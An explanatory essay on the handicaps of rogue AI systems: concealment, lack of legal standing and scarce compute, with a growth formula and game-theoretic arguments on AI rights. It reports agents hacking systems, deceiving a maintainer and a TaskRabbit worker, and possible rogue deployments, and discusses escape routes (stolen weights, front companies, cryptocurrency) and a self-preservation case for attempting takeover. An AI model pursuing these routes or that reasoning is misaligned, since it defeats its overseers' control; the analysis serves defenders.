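# The costs of hiding, illegality and scarce resources for rogue AI systems

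## What a rogue AI system is and why its constraints matter

A rogue AI system is an AI system that persistently acts against the wishes of the people entitled to control it, and outside their control. The defenders are the governments, companies and other lawful bodies that try to prevent, find and stop such systems, together with the AI systems that work for them. A rogue system has to hide, has to find computers and money, and cannot enforce a contract or open a bank account in its own name. These handicaps bear on a common worry that the contest is lopsided because law and oversight bind only the defenders. How severe the handicaps are is partly an empirical question, and people who make their living outside the law have left a good deal of evidence about it.

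Definitions of "rogue" AI differ. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023), calls an autonomous system potentially rogue if it could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applies the word to systems that pursue goals against human interests. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) reserves it for AI that has escaped human control and is pursuing its own goals. A definition based on control is closest to this last usage and leaves open how much harm the system does. This suits a study of costs, since a system that quietly rents servers and harms nobody has the same trouble hiding and paying as one that kills people.

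A writer in Fortune (2026) objected that "going rogue" has become a way to explain failures by AI models whose makers should have set safe limits, and that such metaphors may add to the problem. The objection has some force, because "rogue" suggests a bad character, but the concern here is who can switch the program off.

### What a model needs in order to run

The AI models behind today's chatbots are stored as files of numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes such a model as a network of simple processing nodes. Each weight is the strength of one connection between two nodes. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes, until it performs well. Anyone with the finished file and suitable machines can run the model, and a copy works as well as the original. Compute means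 the chips and electricity needed to train or run a model, and is usually counted in data-centre graphics processors (GPUs).

Training an AI system costs far more than running it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) ran a capable model with 27 billion weights on a single GPU. At the usual two bytes per weight, the model takes up about 54 gigabytes, which fits in the GPU's 80 gigabytes of memory. An AI system that steals a copy of its own weights therefore avoids the largest expense, training, which someone else has already paid for.

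But the file does nothing until a computer runs it. Every step the model takes uses time on a machine that sits in a building, draws power and belongs to someone who expects payment or would object to an intruder. Running more copies, or having each copy reason for longer, takes more machines.

Some developers keep their models' weights on their own servers and sell access. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that nobody can recall an open-weight model after release, that users can remove its safeguards more easily, and that they can run it where no one is monitoring. A rogue system built on an open-weight model would not need to steal the weights.

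Two well-known lists of the remaining tasks both include acquiring money and machines, but only one includes stealing the weights. RepliBench, a set of tests by Black, Stickland and colleagues (2025), measures whether an AI system can copy itself without human help. It divides the job into obtaining resources, getting the weights out, installing them on new machines and persisting there for long periods. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) leaves out the theft of weights because they may already be available. On its list, the system must be able to make money (by freelance work or cybercrime, for example), buy computing power, install and improve itself on new systems, and change course when a plan is failing.

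Copying is less of an obstacle than it was. In experiments by Air and colleagues, models broke into other servers and left working copies of themselves there, and some of those copies then did the same. The targets were easy, each with a single security flaw and no layered defences, and the experimenters had provided them all with suitable GPUs. A rogue system on the open internet would have to find such machines itself.

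### Four kinds of rogue activity

In the summer of 2026, discussion of rogue AI moved from hypothetical scenarios to real incidents. OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while they were being tested. The testing organisation METR examined the attack in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute also disclosed that models in its tests had targeted real people and organisations. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that by September AI companies could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments.

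*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026), a post for general readers, distinguishes four things that news reports tend to group together: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration.

Breaking in means gaining unauthorised access to someone else's system, by technical means or by trickery. Human criminals do it every day, and Sourbut puts the yearly damage in the trillions of dollars while calling it largely manageable. An AI agent can break in without escaping first. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* (2026) points out that only the Hugging Face attack, of the incidents disclosed by early August, involved a break-out. In the others, the models already had internet access, because an outside evaluator had left it on by mistake or because the AI Security Institute wanted to test them under real conditions.

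An agent breaks out when it gets past the limits of an environment built to contain it, such as a test network with no route to the internet. Its commands and messages then reach outside machines, but its weights may still be on the developer's servers. In that case, the developer can end the episode by stopping those servers.

In a full escape, an AI system's weights are copied to machines that the developer does not control, and the copy runs there. The developer cannot shut it down, but the copy also has no one to pay its bills.

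In insider infiltration, an AI operates covertly inside a developer's own systems. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* uses the term "rogue deployment" for a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and concluded that agents at these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not make them highly robust. It expected their robustness to increase substantially within months. METR had unusual access for an outsider, including to the models' raw reasoning, but the companies could redact information and could have withdrawn without it becoming public.

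In October 2026, Sourbut wrote that breaking in and breaking out had already happened, while full escape and insider infiltration were hypothetical but perhaps near. METR's assessment is compatible with this because it concerns what agents could have started, which METR had judged plausible months earlier.

The distinction matters because the agent faces different constraints in each case. An agent that breaks out of a test still runs on the developer's chips and spends none of its own money. If it stops when the test stops, it hardly counts as a rogue AI system in the lasting sense. A covert deployment inside a company also uses its machines for free, but it operates close to the people best placed to notice it. Only an escaped copy has to obtain all of its own resources.

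One kind of rogue AI system can lead to another. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), on detecting loss of control from public information, describes a hypothetical case in which an agent at an AI company first obtains extra compute through requests that look legitimate. It then uses stolen credentials to copy its weights to outside cloud servers. Later it pays for more machines with cryptocurrency it earned by reporting software flaws.

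### The worry and the reply

The worry is that defenders must respect limits that a rogue AI system can ignore. A company that learns of a rogue copy on someone else's server generally has no right to break in and delete it. Its own AI systems may have to wait for a human's approval before they do anything drastic. Defenders also have to consider bystanders, since cutting power to a data centre cuts off all its other customers. In one of the AI Security Institute's tests, according to Transformer, an agent trying to slip malicious code into a public software project invented several identities and used them to persuade a real maintainer to approve it. A defender who worked that way could face prosecution. Threats may not help either. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that deterrence only works on an adversary who weighs punishment, and that sanctions, legal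 liability and even force may lose their effect on an AI system able to replicate and secure its own compute.

Operating outside the law creates serious disadvantages for a rogue AI system. It can lie and steal, but it cannot sue anyone who cheats it, and most of those who discover it have a reason to shut it down or report it. The constraints on it are of three kinds: concealment, illegitimacy and scarce resources.

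Concealment cost is the output, speed or scale that an operator gives up to avoid being noticed. The agent in *Signals in the Noise* spreads its resource requests and copying over several weeks, whereas a system with nothing to hide could ask for the machines and start work right away. The size of the loss depends on who is looking. In every incident that Transformer reviewed, detection took at least several days, and in some it took weeks or months. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI systems can do. When detection is slow, an operator gives up little to stay hidden. Small models also make hiding easier. *The Closing Window* (2026) rates it very likely that a catastrophically dangerous model could run on a cluster of machines that nobody monitors.

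Illegitimacy is the lack of recognised legal standing and social acceptance. Other parties can refuse a rogue system's contracts, close its accounts and take away its property, and no court will hear its complaint. Defenders can deliberately add to these difficulties. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes strict identity checks, or proof that the client is human, at cloud providers, online financial services and freelance platforms, where a rogue system could otherwise get machines, money and hired help. A rogue system could avoid some of these checks by using cryptocurrency. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* treats acquiring cryptocurrency as virtually the same as acquiring resources, because it is so easy to exchange for goods and services.

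Scarcity is the most obvious of the three constraints. A newly escaped system has no data centres or employees, while its opponents have many of each. A lawful start-up also starts with little, but it can show investors a business plan, sign a lease and keep its earnings in a bank.

These costs multiply. Suppose a lawful firm rents a GPU for $2 an hour, while a rogue system pays $3 to a middleman who doesn't check who its customers are. The rogue system loses a fifth of its paid hours when providers close its accounts, and it leaves the machines idle for half of the remaining hours to avoid attention. Each hour of useful work then costs $3 ÷ (0.8 × 0.5), or $7.50, nearly four times the lawful price. These figures are invented, and real ones are hard to find. The handicap could also shrink or disappear, since a system running on stolen machines pays no rent, and one that nobody is looking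 for doesn't need to leave them idle.

### Why the measurements come from human outlaws

No escaped AI system has left financial records to study, but human illicit enterprises have left similar evidence. Researchers can compare the prices of illegal drugs with those of legal goods. Darknet markets, which trade on hidden parts of the internet, leave listings and customer reviews. Ransomware gangs, which lock up a victim's files and demand payment, collect their ransoms in cryptocurrency that investigators can sometimes trace. North Korea funds itself under sanctions that close most lawful channels to it. All of them have to hide, do without courts, and get money and equipment through channels that can close without notice.

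Writers on AI risk already compare rogue AI systems to human adversaries. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests that an unleashed AI agent might copy and improve on the methods of North Korea, which has taken billions through computer intrusions and cryptocurrency theft. An AI operating covertly inside an organisation most closely resembles a disloyal employee, and *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, finds that some methods for managing human insiders also apply to AI.

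The comparison with criminal gangs may fail in several ways, some of which favour a rogue system and some of which don't. Bengio observes that an AI system can copy itself onto any number of computers it has access to and pool what the copies learn. A gang that loses its best hacker to prison has to recruit another, but a rogue system that loses a server may have a copy running elsewhere. Criminals also charge partly for the risk of prison or violence, and software may not need that compensation. Defenders looking for a rogue system have to find hardware rather than people, and *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* describes finding that hardware as possibly very difficult or effectively impossible. It treats shutdown as relatively simple while a system is confined to data centres, and much harder once the system has spread to personal computers.

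A rogue AI system is worse off than a criminal in other ways. Unlike a smuggler, it cannot appear in person and has no legal identity or relatives to rely on. A smuggler can lie low for a year on very little money, but an AI system stops running when it loses power. Most people who trade with a drug dealer also know roughly what they are dealing with, and nobody knows how many would knowingly keep supplying an escaped AI system.

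The human data also has gaps. Figures on illicit trade come largely from operations that somebody noticed. They leave out the best-hidden operations, which makes hiding look more costly than it is. They also leave out ventures that never started because the obstacles were too great, which biases the figures the other way.

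## The argument that a rogue AI is handicapped, premise by premise

The case for expecting a rogue AI system to struggle has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A rogue system must hide, or defenders will shut it down.
2. Hiding and illegality raise its costs and limit its size.
3. Defenders start with nearly all of the world's resources.
4. Power depends mainly on how many resources an actor has and how fast they grow.
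5. A rogue system's costs therefore match or exceed the defenders' own handicaps.

### Hiding and its price

In *Contradictory tasks of rogue AI*, Alexey Turchin argues that an escaped AI has three conflicting tasks. It has to hide from people and other AI systems, improve itself to keep up with those systems, and gather money, allies and computing power. A large training run would help it improve but would also attract attention, as would a growing stock of machines. An escaped system could alternate between the tasks, hiding one month and expanding the next. Turchin expects this to take longer than it would for an AI with open access to compute, and rival AI projects would keep advancing in the meantime.

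All this assumes that discovery leads to shutdown, but a system with enough copies in enough places might survive being found. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considered three ways a government could respond to a rogue AI that had already spread around the world: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse that disables electronics, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools sent to fight the rogue system. According to Deep News' summary of the paper, *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), none of the three is reliable and each could do catastrophic damage to bystanders.

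Those are last resorts against a system that has already spread widely. A newly escaped system has few copies, and closing an account or wiping a server may be enough to stop it. Defenders can also keep a system small without finding every copy. The agents seen so far have been easy to catch. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) calls them "incompetent at hiding their traces" and far from causing serious harm. A system therefore most needs to hide early on, when it also has the fewest resources.

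A rogue system may need to hide only what it is, not that it exists. In *Infinite Potential*, an exercise run by the American research organisation RAND, participants played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Everyone could see the attack, but working out who was behind it emerged as a key need. Turchin describes a rogue AI as in some sense another AI start-up that also has to hide its owners and its final goals. Such a front company could rent machines openly as long as nobody investigated it.

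The need to hide can limit the size of the model an AI intruder uses on a computer network. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that a network's defenders can give their own AI tools as much memory, processing power and bandwidth as they can afford. An intruder has to run on the victim's machines or exchange data with a server elsewhere, and either can expose it. Defenders can easily scan a gigabyte of software for weaknesses, but an intruder would risk detection by scanning it on the spot or sending it out, so it may have to use a small model.

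A reader of Turchin's post objected that large training runs are easy to keep secret, since nobody outside the AI companies Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines knew any details of theirs. Turchin called this a good point but replied that the data centres presumably know who their customers are. The comparison is also weak because those companies hide their methods from competitors, while a rogue system has to hide from people who would switch it off.

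The more serious objection is that some rogue systems are not handicapped. An AI running covertly inside a large developer uses the developer's own chips, and even a share too small to be noticed could be more than an escaped copy could rent. Turchin worries more about an AI that makes a pact with the owner of its company, because it could grow openly. Such a system is not rogue as long as the people entitled to control it approve of what it does, and the argument from handicaps gives no reason to worry less about it.

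### Who holds the resources

Governments and companies own the data centres, power stations and banks, so it is hard to dispute that defenders have more resources. That lead might matter a lot even against a more capable opponent. *My response to AI 2027* (2025), by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes this argument against a scenario in which superhuman AI wipes out humanity within a few years. Buterin reasons that if the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories and solar farms by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters by then. Defenders who are somewhat behind would therefore still have far better defences than today's.

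The argument's weak point is that the defenders' resources include their AI systems. If those systems share the rogue system's aims or change sides, the defenders lose part of their lead to the rogue system. Buterin's reply therefore works only if the second-strongest AI is loyal to the defenders.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

The inference that humans would keep their advantage because they start with more resources comes mainly from *The Strategy-Stealing Assumption*, a 2019 essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano supposes that unaligned AI systems, whose goals conflict with those of humans, control 1% of the world's resources and that humans control the other 99%. The humans could divide into 99 groups with 1% each, and every group could gather resources the same way the AI systems do. All 100 parties would then do equally well on average, so humans should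 expect to end up with 99% of the resources.

The strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has a comparable strategy that gains about as much. The influence has to be flexible, meaning that it consists of things that serve almost any goal, such as money, land and machines. The name comes from a proof in the theory of board games that the second player cannot have a guaranteed win if the first player could have used the same plan.

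Christiano also remarks that a majority could do better than keep its share, by coordinating to shut down any unaligned AI systems. A majority that outlaws a rogue AI, closes its accounts and takes its machines is trying to push the AI's share below the 1% that copying alone would leave it.

Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games* gives the mathematics behind the idea. Each of *n* players chooses an action, and the rules then divide a fixed total of 1 among them. The game is symmetric, so if two players swap actions, they also swap shares. Taylor proves that if a coalition has at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players, for some whole number *k* above 1, and knows the other side's strategy, it can secure at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the total on average. Christiano's example is the case *k* = 100.

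In the proof, the majority forms *k* − 1 groups, each as large as the minority, and any players left over can do as they like. Each group copies the minority's strategy, which is a set of probabilities for its possible actions, and draws its own actions independently. Because the game is symmetric, the minority and the *k* − 1 groups all have the same expected share, so the minority's is at most 1/*k*. Smaller majorities can get less than a proportional share. A commenter on the proof noted that in some games a coalition of just under two-thirds of the players cannot get more than half.

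Taylor also describes a game in which a majority takes nearly everything. Every player names a number from 1 to *k*, and only those who named the most popular number share the prize. The majority picks its number at random and keeps it secret, so an outsider has a 1 in *k* chance of guessing it. With 100 numbers, the outsiders get at most 1% on average, even if they make up almost half of the players. Legal recognition works a little like this, since banks and courts honour only the documents that the authorities have issued. An outsider who learns the number is like a successful forger, and Taylor thinks it is easier for a small coalition to spy on a large one than the reverse. The proportional result is less vulnerable to spying because the groups act independently and each needs to coordinate only as well as the minority does.

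However, the majority needs to know something about the minority's strategy to copy it, and a rogue system in hiding conceals its strategy. The resources it uses to hide therefore make its strategy harder to copy, as well as protecting it from shutdown. Taylor also admits that the right way to gather resources depends on an actor's position, so it is unclear what copying another actor's strategy would mean. For example, a method for quietly taking over servers is no use to the company that owns them.

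### Where copying fails

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail and treats it partly as something to work towards. Four bear directly on rogue AI: recklessness, threats, scruples about means, and the unity of the minority.

A system that does not care whether humans survive can accept a plan with, say, a one-in-ten risk of nuclear war. Humans could match it only by running the same risk with their own lives. The system could also threaten to release a pathogen, which could kill people but would not directly endanger a program. It does depend on people to maintain its chips and electricity, which should make it hesitate, at least until machines can do that work. Taylor's proof covers neither the risky plan nor the threat, because the total in the game is always 1 and no player can destroy any of it.

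When people worry about defenders, most have in mind the handicap of scruples about means. A government could in principle pay for its defences by emptying strangers' bank accounts, but most citizens would not want it to, because they care how their side wins. In Taylor's terms, the two sides no longer have the same actions to choose from.

A minority with a single aim can also act together, while the other 99% consists of governments and companies that quarrel with one another. In Taylor's game, these quarrels do limited damage because whatever the majority's groups take from one another stays within the majority. But real quarrels waste resources and can delay a joint decision to shut something down. The minority may also be divided. In Turchin's account, the escaped AI hides from other AI systems as well as from people, because those systems are its competitors.

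The strongest reason to doubt that power follows resources is that a small actor may be able to win with one surprise attack. The majority could do equally well by striking first, but only if it knows that the opponent exists. Copying the attack afterwards would not help the people already killed. How much this matters depends on how easy attack is compared with defence. Kapoor and Narayanan find it plausible that better AI agents will upset the existing balance between the two in computer security. They are not certain, but they think the evidence is enough to justify urgent action.

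### The defenders' side of the comparison

Even if a rogue AI is badly handicapped, the defenders may be more so. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a forum post on AI systems capable of taking over the world, points out that a defensive AI would answer to people and companies who have to obey the law. In reply to the AI researcher Yann LeCun's argument that good AI would stop bad AI, the post says the law may not allow it to. A defensive AI that broke the law anyway could provoke a public backlash, which would be greater the more powerful the AI was.

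Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, is more pessimistic. An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Byrnes argues that even powerful, well-behaved AGIs would fail to protect the world in many scenarios, because attack can be easier than defence, people may not trust the good AGIs, and the good AGIs have limited resources. In the *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, Byrnes also lists "asymmetric advantages" of out-of-control AGIs. They can steal, lie, and cause wars, pandemics and blackouts, and they do not have to coordinate people with different interests.

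Stealing and lying give a rogue system real advantages, but both have drawbacks. A thief gets only part of the value of stolen goods, and a liar loses the trust of anyone who finds out. Whether crime leaves a rogue system ahead of a lawful competitor depends on how large these gains and losses are.

### A formula for growth

Consider an operator that owns its compute and spends all its profit on more. Each unit of compute earns an income *R* per month. A legal operator pays *c* per month to run a unit and *k* to buy a new one. Three further quantities describe the position of an illegal operator:

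- *m* is the illicit price multiple. If *m* is 1.5, the operator pays one and a half times the legal price.
- *f* is the share of income lost to laundering and fraud.
- *h* is the monthly loss rate, the share of units that defenders seize or shut down or that others steal.

After laundering and fraud, a unit brings in (1 − *f*)*R*. Running it costs *mc*, and the rest buys new units at *mk* each. Subtracting the units lost gives the monthly growth rate:

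*g* = [(1 − *f*)*R* − *mc*]/(*mk*) − *h*

The following numbers are invented, with *c* = 4 and *k* = 40 throughout.

| Operator | *R* | *m* | *f* | *h* | Monthly growth | Size after a year, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal firm | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 15% | 5.4 |
| Hidden, moderate prices | 10 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.02 | about 1.5% | 1.2 |
| Hidden, high prices | 10 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.02 | about −0.3% | 0.96 |
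| Hidden, high prices, income from crime | 15 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.02 | 5.5% | 1.9 |

Fairly ordinary handicaps are enough to turn rapid growth into stagnation. A hidden operator that earns half as much again through crime can almost double in a year, but it still falls behind legal firms. If legal firms start with 99% of all compute and everyone grows at the rates in the table, the criminal operator's share drops from 1% to a little under 0.4%.

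The formula is easier to read in another form:

*g* = [(1 − *f*)/*m*] × (*R*/*k*) − *c*/*k* − *h*

High prices and lost income combine in the fraction (1 − *f*)/*m*. With *f* = 0.3 and *m* = 1.5, the fraction is 0.47, so each unit of income buys less than half as much new compute as it would for a legal firm. To grow at the legal firm's 15%, this operator would need an income of about 23 per unit, more than twice what the firm earns. Whether a rogue system could manage that depends on the real values of *m*, *f* and *h*. The prices of illegal goods, the tracing of criminal money and the fate of hidden organisations provide some evidence about these values.

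A fixed loss rate leaves out the possibility that a larger operation is easier to find, in which case *h* rises as the system grows. In the example with income from crime, growth stops once *h* reaches 7.5% a month, so the system would settle at roughly the size that produces that loss rate. There is also no separate term for the time machines spend idle to avoid attention, but that time lowers *R*.

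The formula also assumes that the operator buys its machines. An operator that breaks into other people's computers pays almost nothing for them, so its growth depends on how quickly it finds new machines and how quickly their owners remove it. An insider using its developer's chips is in a similar position.

### Surprise, sabotage and patience

Growth matters less to a system that can do what it wants with the compute it already has. A rogue system with a workable plan for a surprise attack could tolerate shrinking by 0.3% a month, because it would still have 96% of its machines after a year. Its handicaps would protect defenders only if they kept the system from ever growing large enough to prepare the attack.

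Sabotage can improve a system's relative position without any growth. A system that disabled half of its opponents' data centres would nearly double its share of the remaining compute. Defenders would then search much harder for it, which would probably raise *h*, so sabotage on that scale makes most sense for a system that does not expect to stay hidden for long.

Patience could also help a rogue system. At 5.5% a month, it takes about 13 months to double in size, and a system that waits ten years could become very large if its losses stayed low. But waiting is a disadvantage when other AI projects are improving, because a model that escaped this year may be unable to compete with the ones that defenders use in two years.

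Some systems may not be able to wait. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that an AI that wants to survive and expects its developer to delete it has reason to attempt a takeover even if it will probably fail. The post cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who makes a similar point about models that their developers will replace within months. If this is right, the first serious attempts may come from systems too weak to succeed. That would give defenders some warning, though even a failed attempt could do a lot of damage.

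## What an AI system loses by having no legal standing

A developer that deletes a misbehaving AI system is using an ordinary right of ownership. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein explain in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that AI systems have neither rights nor duties under current law, however capable they are, and belong to whoever creates them. The owner may copy, modify, restrict or destroy a system at will, and the courts will back the owner against anyone who interferes.

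A company, like an AI system, is not human, but the law treats it as a person that can hold its own rights and duties. It can sue a customer who doesn't pay, which makes it less risky to deal with strangers. It can call the police if someone steals from its bank account. It can insure itself against rare disasters. Limited liability means its investors can lose only what they put in, which makes it easier to raise money from people who know little about the business.

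In episode 44 of the podcast AXRP (2025), Salib said that making a deal with an AI agent is not exactly illegal, but the human can back out at any time and the agent has no recourse. Salib also thought it was probably illegal for an AI system to hold a bank account. It could keep cryptocurrency instead, but if the head of OpenAI emptied a model's wallet, the law would treat the coins as already belonging to the model's owner.

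In the earlier growth formula, partners who cheat raise *f*, the share of income lost, and owners or thieves who take machines raise *h*, the monthly loss rate. The formula leaves out a lawful firm's ability to borrow and sell shares, so the firm's real lead over a hidden operator is larger than the earlier table suggests.

### Lawbreaking, lack of personality and pursuit

Acting illegally, lacking legal personality and being hunted can each occur without the others. A company that dumps waste in a river has broken the law but still owns its factories. A customer-service chatbot has no legal personality, but nobody is looking for it. A witness hiding from a gang has broken no law and can still own a house.

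An escaped AI system that earned its money honestly would still not be a legal person, and its developer would probably still be looking for it. If it had committed crimes, becoming a legal person would not end the search, since the police also pursue human criminals.

Evidence from human criminals probably understates the difficulties that an AI system with no legal personality would face. Criminals are hindered mostly by illegality and pursuit, but they still have legal rights. A drug dealer cannot sue over a bad shipment, but can own a car, hire a lawyer and demand a fair trial.

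### The case that exclusion leads to conflict

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that AI systems' lack of rights is dangerous for humans. They model humans and AI systems as two players, each of which can attack the other or ignore it. A human attack is anything that stops an AI system from pursuing its goals, including shutdown and retraining. An AI attack is anything that stops humans from pursuing theirs. The payoffs are:

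| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems attack | 1,000 each | AI systems 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI systems ignore | AI systems 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side gets more by attacking, whether the other side attacks (1,000 instead of 0) or not (5,000 instead of 3,000). Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each by leaving each other alone, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Only the order of the payoffs matters, and it rests on several assumptions. Salib and Goldstein explicitly assume that a successful attacker gets the loser's resources, that fighting destroys some of what the sides are fighting over, that a war in which both attack destroys more than a one-sided attack, and that it is better to attack than to defend.

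Under the law, a company that owns a system with the wrong goals gains by replacing it, while other people bear most of the risk that the system retaliates. Threatening the system with punishment doesn't deter it, because it already expects to be deleted.

A simple right not to be deleted would not reliably fix this. Suppose the law forces humans to treat obedient AI systems better, so that the 5,000 from a one-sided human attack is split into 3,500 for humans and 1,500 for the AI systems. An AI system now gets more from obeying than from fighting (1,500 against 1,000), and humans still get more from exploiting AI systems than from ignoring them (3,500 against 3,000). But if the total had been 3,999, no split could give the AI systems more than 1,000 and leave humans more than 3,000. Humans also only lose from such a right, so AI systems would have reason to doubt that it would last.

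Contracts are different because both sides gain from them. In the trading game that Salib and Goldstein add, an honest exchange gives each side 3, and no exchange gives each side 1. Without courts, a cheat gets 5 and the victim 0, which is another prisoner's dilemma. Courts change this by making the cheat pay compensation, which leaves both sides with 2, so each does better by trading honestly. A successful attack yields 5,000, far more than a single trade, but it also ends trade, and 1,667 honest trades would earn each side 5,001. AI systems would also need the right to own property, so they could keep what they earned, and the right to sue anyone who damaged or robbed them.

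The model does not account for players who value later gains less or expect trade to stop. Salib and Goldstein suggest that more trades would make up for this, but that is true only if the players are patient enough. If each trade is worth a fraction *d* of the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − *d*), which exceeds 5,000 only when *d* is above 0.9994. At one trade a day, a player who discounts the future by more than about 20% a year would still attack. More frequent or more valuable trades relax this limit, but a system that expects to be deleted next month would not wait for them.

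Even with contracts, peace isn't certain. A player that expects an attack still does better by attacking, so peace requires each side to believe that the other will choose trade. Salib and Goldstein think that changing the law would help signal an intention to trade.

### Objections to AI rights

One objection is that reputation could substitute for law. The legal scholar Robert Ellickson found that neighbours often settle disputes without courts. Salib and Goldstein reply that reputation works best in small, close-knit groups whose members deal with each other repeatedly, and that an economy of strangers requires more than reputation. A rogue system would find it especially hard to build a reputation, because a recognisable history of dealings also helps investigators.

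Others doubt that humans would have anything to sell to AI systems that are better at everything. The reply relies on comparative advantage. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour should pay an accountant $300 to do her taxes even if she could do them herself in half an hour, because she could earn $500 in that time. An AI system short of chips might likewise pay humans to maintain its servers. But if it were short of energy, which humans also need to live, it might do better to let them starve. Salib conceded on the AXRP podcast that wages could fall below subsistence and that explaining a job to a human might take more effort than the job was worth. If both sides could foresee when trade would stop being worthwhile, they would expect war at that point and each would have reason to strike first.

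Rights could also make AI systems more dangerous, since a system that can own property can buy chips and influence. Salib and Goldstein answer that a system strong enough to threaten humans but too weak to be sure of winning would attack anyway if it had no rights, so granting it rights at worst postpones the attack. They admit that the delay could be disastrous if the system used it to become unbeatable. They would therefore forbid AI systems to improve themselves without oversight and grant them no right to reproduce or to privacy. Those terms would not suit a rogue system that survives by keeping secret copies of itself.

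AI rights also face a moral objection, which is that we don't give thieves property rights in what they steal just because they were able to steal it. *Beyond Control*, a post in favour of AI rights, first replies that governments would bargain with thieves as powerful as themselves. By that reasoning, nobody yet needs to bargain with an escaped system running on a few rented servers. The post also argues that the preferences of a sophisticated AI system deserve moral weight. That is a reason to treat the system decently, but it hardly justifies letting it keep stolen money.

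Finally, a company may not want to build an AI system that can refuse to work for it. Salib suggested that such systems could owe their creators a share of their income, up to a cap. Without such an arrangement, the proposal might mainly slow AI development, which some of its supporters would welcome.

### Duties without rights

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that the law treat AI agents as "legal actors", which have duties but need not have any rights. Developers would have to design agents to refuse to break important laws, such as the core of criminal law, even when their users tell them to. The case for this requirement is strongest for agents that do government work, because legal immunities often protect officials and the state from lawsuits.

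The alternative is an "AI henchman", O'Keefe and colleagues' term for an agent that is loyal to its user and obeys the law only when breaking it would not be worthwhile. They compare it to a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit. They expect a market for henchmen to arise by default. The countermeasures they consider include rules that nullify the legal effect of henchmen's actions and technical barriers that keep henchmen off large computing systems.

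Salib and Goldstein want to give AI systems something to lose, so that fines and bans can deter them, while O'Keefe and colleagues want to design systems that would obey the law even if nobody could punish them. The second approach gives little direct protection against rogue systems, because they exist only where that design has failed or someone has undone it. It could still hinder them, because if most of the AI agents that sell server space or process payments follow the law, fewer will knowingly deal with a rogue system.

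### Borrowing someone else's standing

A system with no legal standing can still act through a person or company that has it. In a safety test that Salib and Goldstein recount, GPT-4 had to hire a TaskRabbit worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep bots out. When the worker asked why it needed help, the model pretended to be a blind person. An AI system could also find an employer who takes it for a remote worker, as North Korean IT workers do under false identities, or it could operate through a company with human directors. A state that chose to protect the system could supply the workers, the employer and the company.

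Legally, an account held on an AI system's behalf belongs to the associate, the person or company whose name is on it, who can close it or keep the money. Suppose that a system earns $100,000 a month and pays an associate 10% of this to hold its savings. Once the balance reaches $1 million, the associate can gain as much by taking it as from 100 months of fees. The fee also has to cover the associate's risk of prosecution, unless the associate doesn't know who the client is. In that case, the arrangement may end when the client's identity is discovered.

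Dividing the money among more people reduces the temptation but raises the risk that someone will expose the system. If each of 20 associates has a 1% chance of giving the system away in any month, the chance that at least one does so is about 18%. These numbers are invented, but any system that depends on people faces the same trade-off.

A front company offers more because it can insure its property and sue in its own name. But it also has to file accounts and pay taxes, its directors can legally sell everything it owns, and anyone it sues may ask in court who really runs it. As *Law-Following AI* points out, the law regulates companies through the humans who act for them, so the authorities usually have someone to question.

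### Companies with no human members

The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued in a 2014 article, *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, that American law may allow a limited liability company to exist without members, as its owners are called. A founder could write an operating agreement that commits the company to follow a program's decisions, and then leave. If the company survived without members, the program could act through a legal person able to own property and make contracts.

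Lynn LoPucki, in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), accepted that such companies were possible but considered them dangerous. He argued that criminals could use them and that states competing for company registrations have little reason to ban them. Matthew Scherer, in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), disputed Bayern's reading of the statutes and doubted that courts would accept a result that legislators never intended. Many company laws dissolve a company that has no members for an extended period.

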